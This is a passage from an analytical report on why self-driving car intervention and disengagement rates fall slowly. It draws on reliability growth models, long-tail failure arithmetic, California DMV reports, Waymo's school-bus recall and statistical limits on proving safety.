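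## Why intervention rates may fall slowly or stop falling

Even if engineers successfully repair each fault as soon as they see it, how quickly the intervention rate falls depends on how many of the system's faults are rare. A system with a few equally common faults can become almost perfect quickly, while one with a long tail of rare faults improves more and more slowly.

### Two growth curves

Reliability engineers treat failures as random events with some rate per mile. The rate is constant if the software and conditions don't change. If engineers repair faults along the way, the rate should fall, and a reliability growth curve describes how. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fits several curves from software engineering to the records of California test cars. Two of these curves, Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz,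 give very different long-run predictions.

In the Musa-Okumoto curve, the failure rate after exposure *t* is

θ₂ ÷ (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

Here θ₂ is the starting rate, and θ₁ controls how quickly it falls. Once *t* is large, the rate is close to 1/(θ₁t), so ten times the exposure gives a tenth of the rate. The total number of failures never stops growing, with about as many between 10 and 100 million miles as between 1 and 10 million.

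The Gompertz curve has three parameters of its own, and θ₂ and θ₃ lie between 0 and 1. It gives the total number of failures up to exposure *t* as

θ₁ × (θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃)

As *t* grows, this total approaches θ₁(1 − θ₃), so the system has a finite number of failures and eventually runs out of them. The failure rate may rise at first, but in the long run each extra unit of exposure multiplies it by θ₂.

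Hong and colleagues measure *t* in days and multiply the rate by each car's mileage. It is simpler here to measure *t* in miles. The table shows what each curve predicts for a fleet that starts at 10 interventions per 1,000 miles and reaches 1 after a million miles. (The Gompertz column uses a θ₃ close to 1, so that the rate falls from the start.)

| Miles driven | Musa-Okumoto, per 1,000 miles | Gompertz, per 1,000 miles |
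|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 2 million | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 3 million | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 0.11 | 0.000000001 |

The last Gompertz figure is one intervention per trillion miles, which no car could achieve because burst tyres alone would cause more interventions than that. An operator who chose the wrong curve after the first million miles would badly misjudge how many staff it will need later. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore don't rely on any single growth curve. They measure the errors in each curve's past forecasts and use them to correct the next one. They recommend using the corrected forecasts to help plan tests.

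### What a long tail does to the rate

A simple model of repairs shows why a real system might follow one curve or the other. Suppose failure type *i* occurs at random *rᵢ* times per mile on average, and engineers repair it for good after its first appearance. The chance that it has not yet appeared after *t* miles is exp(−rᵢt). Until it appears, it contributes *rᵢ* to the failure rate, and afterwards it contributes nothing. The expected remaining rate is therefore

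R(t) = Σ rᵢ × exp(−rᵢt)

If all *N* types are equally common, the rate is N × r × exp(−rt), which falls exponentially. For example, with ten types that each occur once per 10,000 miles, the rate drops tenfold every 23,000 miles.

Suppose there are also ten types that each occur once per 100,000 miles, ten that each occur once per million, and so on down to once per ten billion. These 60 rarer types raise the starting rate by only 11%, but they soon account for nearly all the remaining failures.

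| Miles driven | Common types only, failures per 1,000 miles | With the rarer types, failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.047 |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 0.0047 |
| 10 million | practically 0 | 0.00047 |

With the rarer failure types included, each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much driving as the one before. After a million miles, engineers have seen nearly all the types that occur once per 100,000 miles but few of those that occur once per ten million. Most of the remaining failures come from types that occur about once per million miles, and finding those takes millions more miles. If every tenfold range of rarity contains *k* types, the combined rate of the undiscovered types after *t* miles is roughly k/(2.3t). The Musa-Okumoto curve also falls in proportion to 1/t in the long run.

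A growing fleet can hide this slowdown. If its total mileage grows tenfold every two years, its failure rate falls tenfold over the same period, which looks like steady exponential progress when plotted against time. But the fleet still encounters about ten new types of failure every two years, so the public would keep hearing about strange new incidents even though each mile was getting safer.

Philip Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving safety, gave a starker example in slides for a NASA workshop. Two cars each have an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, its engineers have seen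 only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

The repair formula gives the same 1.01 million. For the car with 100 kinds, it predicts a failure rate more than 20,000 times lower. The two cars start with the same failure rate, so an operator cannot tell from that rate alone which one it has. The share of failures that are repeats is more informative. If almost every failure is of a new kind, the engineers have found only a small part of the tail.

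Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concluded that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) adds that many rare cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign around. If a street scene can contain 100 ordinary features, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Most of these combinations need no special response, but nobody can check them all on the road.

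### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years at Tesla, describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each extra nine cuts failures tenfold. Karpathy said in a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, that "every single nine is the same amount of work". By his rough estimate, Tesla gained two or three nines in those five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

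This sounds more optimistic than the long-tail result, in which each nine takes ten times as many miles as the last. The two are compatible if "work" means repairs. In the example with 70 types of failure, engineers make about ten repairs for each nine, whether it is the second or the sixth, but finding the failures to repair takes ten times as much driving each time. A company can keep adding nines at the steady pace Karpathy describes only if its mileage grows exponentially or if it finds rare failures without waiting for them to happen on the road.

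### Finding and fixing failures faster

Simulation is the most obvious way to find rare failures sooner. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). If simulated miles contained the same hazards as real ones, this 500-fold increase in exposure would add almost three nines of reliability.

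A simulator can also make dangerous situations much more common. They are rare in ordinary driving, a problem that *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) compares to learning to diagnose a rare disease. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses adaptive importance sampling to concentrate the simulations on conditions likely to end badly. The method then corrects for this when estimating how often failures would occur in normal traffic.

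Repairs can be cheap in simulation too. *FixDrive* (2025) describes a tool that examines a near miss or traffic violation and writes a short script to change the car's behaviour, for $0.08 per violation. In one test case, a car turned right without yielding to traffic going straight. The tool's scripts for eight scenarios were also run on all the official scenarios, on three maps, for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car still completed every scenario it had completed before, and it caused none of the accidents that remained.

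This is good evidence that engineers can repair known faults without breaking other behaviour, at least in a simulator. It is weaker evidence about the long tail of rare hazards, because a simulator can only reveal hazards that its designers or models can generate. Koopman expects artificially generated data to help with unusual combinations, but thinks it probably won't be enough.

Sharing data between fleets has a limited benefit. If five equally large companies pooled everything they learned, each would have five times the exposure. In the long-tail example, this would cut the failure rate to a fifth at best, which is less than the tenfold reduction needed to add one nine of reliability.

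More general models could make a bigger difference, because one repair might fix a whole family of failures. If a car learns what a person directing traffic wants, it may no longer matter whether that person is a police officer, a construction worker or a parent outside a school. If repairing all the failures in one tenfold range of rarity also removed 90% of the failure types in every rarer range, each tenfold increase in exposure would cut the failure rate a hundredfold instead of tenfold. This is the best argument for expecting intervention rates to fall quickly, but it depends on how far repairs generalise in practice. The 96 robots described in the previous section improved a great deal by learning from the fleet's successes, but each policy handled only one task in a laboratory.

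### Repairs that don't last and updates that add faults

The repair model assumes that engineers fix each fault for good and never create new ones. Waymo's trouble with school buses casts doubt on both assumptions.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software update. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo identified the fault in October and finished installing a fix on 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations over the fault.

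Waymo said that after the fix its cars did better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the violations continued, and in November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo said every car had it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

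This doesn't prove that the original fault remained. In the January case in Austin, the software stopped the car and requested help, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. One kind of violation can have several causes, and each needs its own fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

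Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is harder to correct in systems that use end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Engineers have to work out which extra training data will change the behaviour, because they cannot simply rewrite a faulty rule.

Unreliable repairs slow progress but don't stop it. If each repair has a 50% chance of working, engineers need to see a fault twice on average, so a fleet has to drive twice as far to reach the same failure rate. New faults are worse because they can stop the rate from falling. Suppose each software release halves the existing failure rate but adds new faults worth 0.05 failures per 1,000 miles. A rate that starts at 1 failure per 1,000 miles falls to 0.55 after one release and 0.33 after two, but it never falls below 0.1, because at that rate each release adds as many failures as it removes.

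### Expansion into harder conditions

Expansion can also keep an operator's overall intervention rate from falling, even if its cars improve everywhere they drive. A new city brings unfamiliar road layouts, weather and local habits. Koopman's examples from Pittsburgh include kitchen chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light goes green.

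Suppose cars need 1 intervention per 1,000 miles during their first year in a city. If the operator expands so fast that half of its miles are always in first-year cities, its overall rate cannot fall below 0.5 per 1,000 miles, even if the cars need no interventions in its other cities.

Operators may deliberately expand when their intervention rates fall. An operator that enters a harder city whenever its rate drops below some target will keep its overall rate near that target for years. This plateau doesn't mean the technology has failed, but the operator still needs people. According to a headline in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold to 20,000 vehicles, so its overall rate may be a poor measure of how quickly its software is improving. Rates for each city, grouped by how long the cars have driven there, would be a much better measure.

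### When help is cheap enough

Some operators may decide that further improvement isn't worth the money. Vogt took this view of Cruise's remote assistance, seeing no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", as Gizmodo reported.

Waymo's figures show why this can make sense. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, its 70 remote assistance posts would cost about $18 million a year. If staffing fell in proportion to requests, halving the requests would save $9 million a year, halving them again $4.5 million, and a third halving $2.3 million. With a long tail, each halving also takes twice as much driving as the one before, so at some point the engineers are more useful elsewhere. This economic plateau can end when the fleet grows, because the same improvement saves ten times as much in a fleet ten times as large.

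This argument applies only to failures that remote staff can handle cheaply. A silent failure, one that never alerts the staff, costs nothing in wages but can kill someone, so a company should keep working on silent failures long after it has stopped trying to reduce routine confirmations. A car can therefore keep getting safer after its intervention rate has levelled off for economic reasons.

### What a low rate can prove

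Deciding whether to remove the human backup requires evidence about failures that may not have happened yet. Under the statistical rule of three, if a system has run for *n* miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n* per mile. This means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The rule works because the chance of no failures over *n* miles at a true rate *p* is exp(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

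By this rule, driving 30,000 miles without an intervention shows that the rate is below 1 per 10,000 miles, and a large fleet can cover that distance in an hour or two. But if the test requires a perfect record, one unlucky event can fail a good system. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, design tests that allow a set number of disengagements. Their method balances the risk of passing an unreliable car against the risk of failing a reliable one, and uses a different statistical model if the software improves during the test.

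A low death rate is much harder to demonstrate. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. They concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate safety through driving alone.

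Fleets have grown so much that the time estimate is out of date. At four million miles a week, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But that distance is enough only if no one dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about five billion miles, or 24 years at Waymo's pace. That means distinguishing about 43 deaths from the roughly 54 that human drivers would cause over the same distance.

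A low intervention rate cannot replace this evidence. A fleet that needs one intervention per 10,000 miles would have about 9,000 interventions over the distance in which human drivers cause one death. To estimate the rate of deadly failures from the intervention rate, we would also need to know how often people miss a failure and how often a missed failure kills someone.

### Adding what engineers already know

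The rule of three doesn't account for what engineers knew before the cars went on the road. They may have tested the software in simulation or verified a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating it as the miles accumulate. But when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which may rest on assumptions that nobody can justify.

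Zhao, Strigini and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". Many sets of starting probabilities fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. In the simplest case, it places the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above the acceptable limit, because a car with that rate is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect by driving.

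If *θ* is the starting confidence that the car meets its design goal *ε*, and *p* is the highest acceptable failure rate, the distance without a failure needed for 95% confidence is approximately

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a system matches human drivers on deaths takes 69 million test miles if *θ* is 90% and 476 million if it is 10%. Solid evidence before the road test can therefore save about 200 million miles compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure, while weak evidence adds about as many. The method is limited because an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test miles, so the conclusion then depends entirely on whether that confidence was justified.

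### Why new software weakens old evidence

All these calculations assume the car stays the same, but the fourth premise requires the operator to keep changing it. Each improvement makes the earlier miles less relevant. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends treating every software change as a repair and retesting whatever it may have affected, because evidence about the old version may no longer be valid.

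Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives an update after completing the 69 million miles without a death. The table shows their calculation of how many more miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Extra miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is at least as good as the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The assessor cannot tell from the old car's good record whether the update made the car worse, and a 20% chance that it did is too large to ignore. The assessor also started with 90% confidence that the original car met its design goal, which is stronger than 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. The same calculation applies when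 an operator moves a car to a new city.

The August and November 2025 releases in the school-bus recall were 11 weeks apart. At Waymo's current pace, software in use for that long would cover about 44 million miles, less than the 69 million needed even with strong prior evidence. Many updates change very little, so requiring every version to start from zero would be too strict. But an operator that relies on miles driven with older software needs good reasons to believe that the new version is no worse, such as tests that replay every past failure or a separate safety system that the update doesn't change.

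A falling intervention rate doesn't show that the latest version is more reliable than the one before it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average while some updates make it less reliable. A growth curve fitted to past failures would keep predicting improvement after a bad update until new failures began to appear. The forecast is therefore least trustworthy for the version now on the road.

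## Intervention rates in self-driving records

California's disengagement reports are the longest public record of how often self-driving cars have needed a person to take over. They begin in September 2014, and the last full reporting year ended in November 2025, before the DMV switched to the measures described earlier. The leading companies' rates fell a great deal over those eleven years, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from better driving, because the roads, the vehicles and the companies reporting kept changing.

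Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, drove 424,331 miles on public roads in the first reporting period, according to Fortune (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *Google's self-driving cars still need humans, says company report* counts 341 disengagements. Technical faults caused 272 of them, and in the other 69 the test driver took over to avoid a possible accident. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that the company had 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles in the next period. Its rate therefore fell by about three quarters in a year.

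The table continues Waymo's series and adds three other companies. The figures for 2017 and 2020 come from The Robot Report. Those for 2018 and 2019 come from Hong and colleagues' analysis of the state's data and from Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. Cruise's 2018 figures are its two-year total minus the figures in its 2019 report.

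| Company | Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2015 (from September 2014) | 424,331 | 341 | 0.80 |
| Waymo | 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 0.20 |
| Waymo | 2017 | – | – | 0.18 |
| Waymo | 2018 and 2019 together | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 |
| Cruise | 2018 | 447,621 | 86 | 0.19 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
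| Cruise | 2020 | – | – | 0.035 |
| Zoox | 2017 | – | – | 6.3 |
| Zoox | 2018 and 2019 together | 97,780 | 58 | 0.59 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 |
| Nuro | 2019 | 68,762 | 34 | 0.49 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 0.49 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 |

Waymo's intervention rate in 2025 was about a fifteenth of its first recorded rate, but most of that fall happened by 2016. Between 2018–19 and 2025 the rate fell by only 37%, or about 7% a year.

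Cruise's rate fell much faster, by 57% in 2019 and by another 57% in 2020, when the company announced one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles. For the second half of 2020, it claimed more than 60,000 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report. If Cruise drove as much as it had in 2019, that would mean about seven disengagements in six months, so one or two more would have changed the figure noticeably. Cruise advertised its result even though it had also called the reports misleading.

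In 2023, Cruise's driverless cars started a remote assistance session every 4 to 5 miles, about 6,000 times as often as its test drivers had reported disengagements in 2020. The two rates count very different events, so nobody could have estimated one from the other.

An average for the whole industry would be even less informative. In 2016, Waymo drove over 95% of the miles but had only 124 of the 2,578 disengagements. The other eight companies together had at least 73 disengagements per 1,000 miles, more than 370 times Waymo's rate. In 2017, Mercedes recorded a disengagement almost every mile and Nissan one every 208 miles. Some of this gap must reflect differences in software, but Robohub points out that the companies also use different roads and that their test drivers differ in how readily they take over.

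Sudden improvements can be just as hard to interpret. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 miles in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), while driving far fewer test miles. A change in the routes or in what the company reported seems at least as likely an explanation as a hundredfold improvement in the software.

The record also contained no disengagement rate for Uber when one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. Uber had said earlier that year that it would not have to file a disengagement report in California until January 2019, and California's rules did not apply in Arizona anyway.

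### Fitting trends to the reports

Researchers soon looked for patterns in these reports. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) related disengagements per mile to total miles driven, using reports up to 2017, according to Hong and colleagues' literature review. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) fitted linear regressions to the same two quantities for 2016 and 2017, and Merkel (2018) fitted curves to combined counts from 2015 to 2017. Lv and colleagues (2018) studied the causes of disengagements and found that software problems and limitations were the most common in 2014 and 2015.

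A fall in the intervention rate as total miles rise does not by itself support the fourth premise, that experience on the road lowers the need for people. A company's total miles can only rise, and its sensors, simulators and engineering staff usually improve over the same years. If the company bought better sensors but learned nothing from the road, the rate would still fall as the miles accumulated.

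Hong and colleagues had better data because, from December 2017, companies reported the exact date of each disengagement instead of a monthly total. This let them follow individual cars. The 482 cars they followed, from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox, had 479 disengagements in the two years to November 2019. In their model, a baseline rate shows whether disengagements per 1,000 miles are rising or falling, regardless of how far each car drives.

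They fitted the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz curves from the previous section to this baseline, along with a third growth curve, the Weibull. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces that can follow almost any pattern. The best growth curves showed falling rates for Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai and a constant rate for Zoox.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published a simpler analysis of the same 479 events. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and estimated a steady percentage change in the disengagement rate. Yili Hong co-wrote both papers. The table compares the results, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors in the newer paper.

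| Company | Start and end of the fitted curve, per 1,000 miles (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change (Pan and colleagues) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony.ai | 10 to 0.1 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 0.6 throughout | +1% | −4% to +5% |

The papers agree about Cruise. A fall of 7% a month compounds to about 58% a year, which matches the drop in Cruise's annual rate from 2018 to 2019. The rate fell by almost the same percentage in 2020, after the data in both papers end, so the trend would have been a good forecast for at least another year.

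Pony.ai did improve, but probably by less than the hundredfold fall in its disengagement rate suggests. During the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. Hong and colleagues warn that the estimate is very uncertain because the high starting rate depends almost entirely on those two cars.

### Why the two analyses disagree about Waymo

In the newer paper, Waymo's intervention rate fell by an estimated 2% a month, but the data are also consistent with no change. The 95% range for the total change between the first month and the last runs from a 70% fall to a rise of about 25%.

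The evidence for a trend in Waymo's disengagements is too weak to rule out chance, mainly because the monthly figures had about twice the variance expected if disengagements were independent of one another. One software fault might cause several disengagements in the same month, for example, or the cars might spend a month on harder routes. Pan and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the ratio of actual to expected variance, in this case √2.03, or about 1.4. Without this adjustment, Waymo's trend looks weakly negative.

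Hong and colleagues tested for one kind of extra variation, whether some cars were more prone to disengagements than others from the same company, and found almost no sign of it. Both results can be right, because a new software release or a move to harder streets could affect the whole fleet in the same month without making any one car stand out.

The two papers also fit trends of different shapes. Hong and colleagues describe Waymo's rate as falling over the two years, but the parameters they publish for its Gompertz curve imply that it first rose, from about 0.076 to 0.094 per 1,000 miles over eight months, and then fell to about 0.056. A steady monthly trend fitted to a rise followed by a fall will be shallow, even if the later improvement is real. The spline also fitted Waymo's data much better than any of the growth curves, which suggests that the rate rose and fell in ways those curves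 miss.

I find the newer analysis more convincing as a test of whether Waymo improved, because the older paper compared growth curves with each other and did not test Waymo's fall against a constant rate. Waymo may still have improved, even though the result was "not distinguishable from zero". Pan and colleagues conclude only that a company with such data should keep monitoring rather than report progress. This is a problem for the fifth premise, which treats a falling rate as grounds for removing people, because Waymo's rate did not show a clear fall even after 2.7 million test miles in two years, more than the other three companies combined.

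Zoox's flat trend is even less certain. Zoox recorded 58 disengagements in under 100,000 miles, so few that its underlying rate could have more than halved or more than tripled. The flat trend did not last, and by 2025 Zoox reported a rate 36 times lower than in those two years.

Forecasts for Waymo are also uncertain because two years of data from the company, which has the most test miles, were not enough to establish which of two curves fits better. The Gompertz curve, which implies that failures will eventually run out, had an AIC score of 2,769.70. The Musa-Okumoto curve, which implies a long tail of failures that never ends, scored 2,769.78. AIC rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better, so the two curves are practically tied.

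### The best cars leave the record

The California DMV warns against using the reports to compare companies. In 2025, Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo 19,234, but these figures don't establish that Zoox's cars were three times as reliable. They leave out Waymo's commercial service, which runs under a deployment permit. Waymo's figure is based on 3.3 million test miles, fewer than its whole fleet now drives in a week.

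A company tends to deploy a system where it works best and keep testing it elsewhere. Suppose a fleet drives 900,000 easy miles with 9 disengagements and 100,000 hard miles with 11. Its rate is 0.02 per 1,000 miles. If the easy miles move to a deployment permit and are no longer counted, the reported rate rises more than fivefold, to 0.11, even though the cars drive no worse.

This probably explains much of the slow fall in Waymo's rate since 2019. The long-tail model in the previous section predicts that the failure rate falls in proportion to the miles driven. By November 2016, Waymo had driven more than 2.3 million autonomous miles, and by February 2026 it had published safety results for 127 million driverless miles, about 55 times as many. Under this model, a rate of 0.20 per 1,000 miles would have fallen to about 0.004. The test cars' rate in 2025 was 0.052, roughly 15 times higher.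 It can't be determined from the reports whether Waymo learned more slowly than the model predicts, or whether the test cars were just trying new software and harder streets while the mature service was not counted.

Cars without a safety driver cause the opposite distortion while they are under a testing permit. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that about 553,000 of the 4.5 million test miles in 2024 were driverless. Nobody in those cars could take over, so adding their miles to the total would lower the disengagement rate even if the driving had not improved.

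The group of companies changes too. Total test mileage fell by half in 2024, from 9.07 million miles in 2023 (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024). Twenty permit holders did no testing on public roads in 2024, and nine companies that filed reports for that year have since stopped testing and left the programme. If the weakest companies are the most likely to leave, the industry's average improves when they do.

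### Nuro's reversal

Nuro is the clearest recent example of a worsening disengagement rate. It averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Chance cannot explain the change, because at its 2024 rate Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 mileage, and it had 244.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, cites the figures as evidence that Nuro's technology is not ready for the robotaxi service it plans with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. The group was also campaigning against an Uber-backed ballot measure that would limit the fees of injured people's lawyers. The group's article includes no explanation from Nuro. Its headline says that Nuro's cars "could not go 700 miles without human intervention", but 646 miles is an average, not a maximum. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would be longer than 700 miles.

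The new robotaxi may be part of the reason for the reversal. Nuro told Markey that it now supplies its software to carmakers and ride services, and the service with Uber was due to start in San Francisco. A new vehicle has different sensors and handles differently, and dense city streets are harder to drive on than quiet ones. Nuro may also have told its drivers to take over sooner, or its software may have worsened. The reported rate is not enough to tell which of these caused the reversal.

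Nuro's earlier record is also strange, because its disengagement rate barely changed between 2019, when it was one per 2,022 miles, and 2024, when it was one per 2,044. Nuro's software probably improved over those five years while the company took on harder driving, a combination that can keep an expanding operator's overall rate level. Even so, an investor or regulator who expected the number of interventions to fall with experience would have waited five years and then seen it triple.

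### What driverless services do not publish

Once a service has no safety driver, the nearest equivalent of a disengagement is a session with remote staff. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often these sessions occur, according to his office's report. Markey also asked how often the remote worker's input changes what the car was going to do. That number would be especially useful because it would separate quick confirmations from cases in which the software had the wrong plan.

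The companies avoided the question about frequency. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question but answered the ones before and after it, then referred to trade secrets in general terms. Nuro argued that disclosing details of its operations could create security weaknesses or reveal confidential information. Zoox explained when its cars request help but not how often, and Motional gave only the change in the mix of requests discussed earlier.

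May Mobility gave the best argument for not publishing intervention rates. It said that its rate changes constantly as the technology develops, and that without common definitions, companies' figures can't be compared and could mislead people. California's experience with disengagement reports supports this. But the argument applies only to comparisons between companies. May Mobility could still publish its own rate each year, using a fixed definition, to show whether it was falling.

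In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it records requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. It says requests grow more slowly than miles, and it expects the "significant rate of improvement" to continue. Waymo gives two reasons for withholding the numbers, which are hard to reconcile. The first is that the raw number of requests "is not material to understanding the performance" of its system, because the software resolves most of them before a person answers. The second is that publishing the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress.

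A number that shows how fast engineers are improving the system can hardly be irrelevant to how well it performs. Waymo's first reason is a fair objection to counting every request, but the company could leave out requests that the software resolves and publish only those that a person answered. It could also publish the change since an earlier year without giving the current level. If Waymo said, for example, that requests per mile had fallen by 60% since 2023, rivals would learn much less than from a breakdown by city, and outsiders could still check the claim that the rate has "materially" fallen.

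No operator appears to have published a request rate since these letters, although unsourced estimates circulate. The most specific figure for any driverless fleet is still the one Cruise gave in 2023, shortly before it stopped operating robotaxis. The public therefore knows more about interventions in test cars with a driver on board than in services that have already removed the driver.

### Tesla's supervised system

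Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in Tesla's customer cars, is missing from California's reports for a different reason. The DMV does not require reports for systems below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, which are those a driver must supervise at all times. Tesla publishes its own safety reports on the system, but the results that have drawn the most attention are about crashes rather than takeovers.

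Even a full count of takeovers would be hard to interpret. Owners take over when the software is about to hit something, but also when they want to park, choose a different lane or avoid annoying the driver behind. The car can record that a person turned the wheel, but not reliably why. Tesla would have to decide which takeovers had prevented a crash, as test companies in California had to decide which ones were necessary for safety, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer.

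Some owners log their own takeovers, so Tesla does not control the results. But the drivers who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. They may be enthusiasts who give the software more time to correct itself, or critics who take over early. They also decide for themselves which takeovers count as critical. Owners can switch the system off on roads where it has performed badly, so the logs tend to omit its worst miles, whereas California's reports omit its best. As owners learn where not to use the software, their takeover rate can fall without any software update.

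The mix of roads affects the intervention rate here too. The share of non-highway miles in Tesla's reports rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a Tesla sceptic. If a car needed 10 takeovers per 1,000 non-highway miles and 1 per 1,000 highway miles, this change alone would raise its overall rate by 13%, from 4.2 to 4.8.

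Crashes are easier to define than takeovers, and they have been rising. In the first nine months of 2026, the newsletter Motorhead counts 414 airbag-deployment crashes off the highway, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It reports that crashes grew faster than miles driven. A shift towards harder city roads may explain part of the increase off the highway, but it cannot explain more crashes per mile on highways.

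These crashes still don't show whether the software or its supervisors got worse. Suppose the system makes 1,000 dangerous errors over some distance and drivers catch 990 of them, so that 10 lead to crashes. Crashes would double if the software made 2,000 errors and drivers still caught 99%, or if it made the same 1,000 errors and drivers caught only 980. Takeovers would rise from 990 to 1,980 in the first case and fall to 980 in the second. If Tesla published a reliable count of safety takeovers alongside the crashes, the count would help show whether the company needed to repair its software or keep its drivers more alert.

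## How self-driving services were released in stages

The fifth premise, that a falling intervention rate justifies reducing human backup, gets little support from the records of several companies that have removed the safety driver from their cars. Waymo, which has published a detailed account of how it decides whether to remove the driver, relies mainly on predicted crashes, strandings and traffic violations. Cruise's disengagement rate fell steeply in the years before it lost its permits, and Nuro removed the safety driver a year after its disengagement rate had tripled.

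### The usual steps

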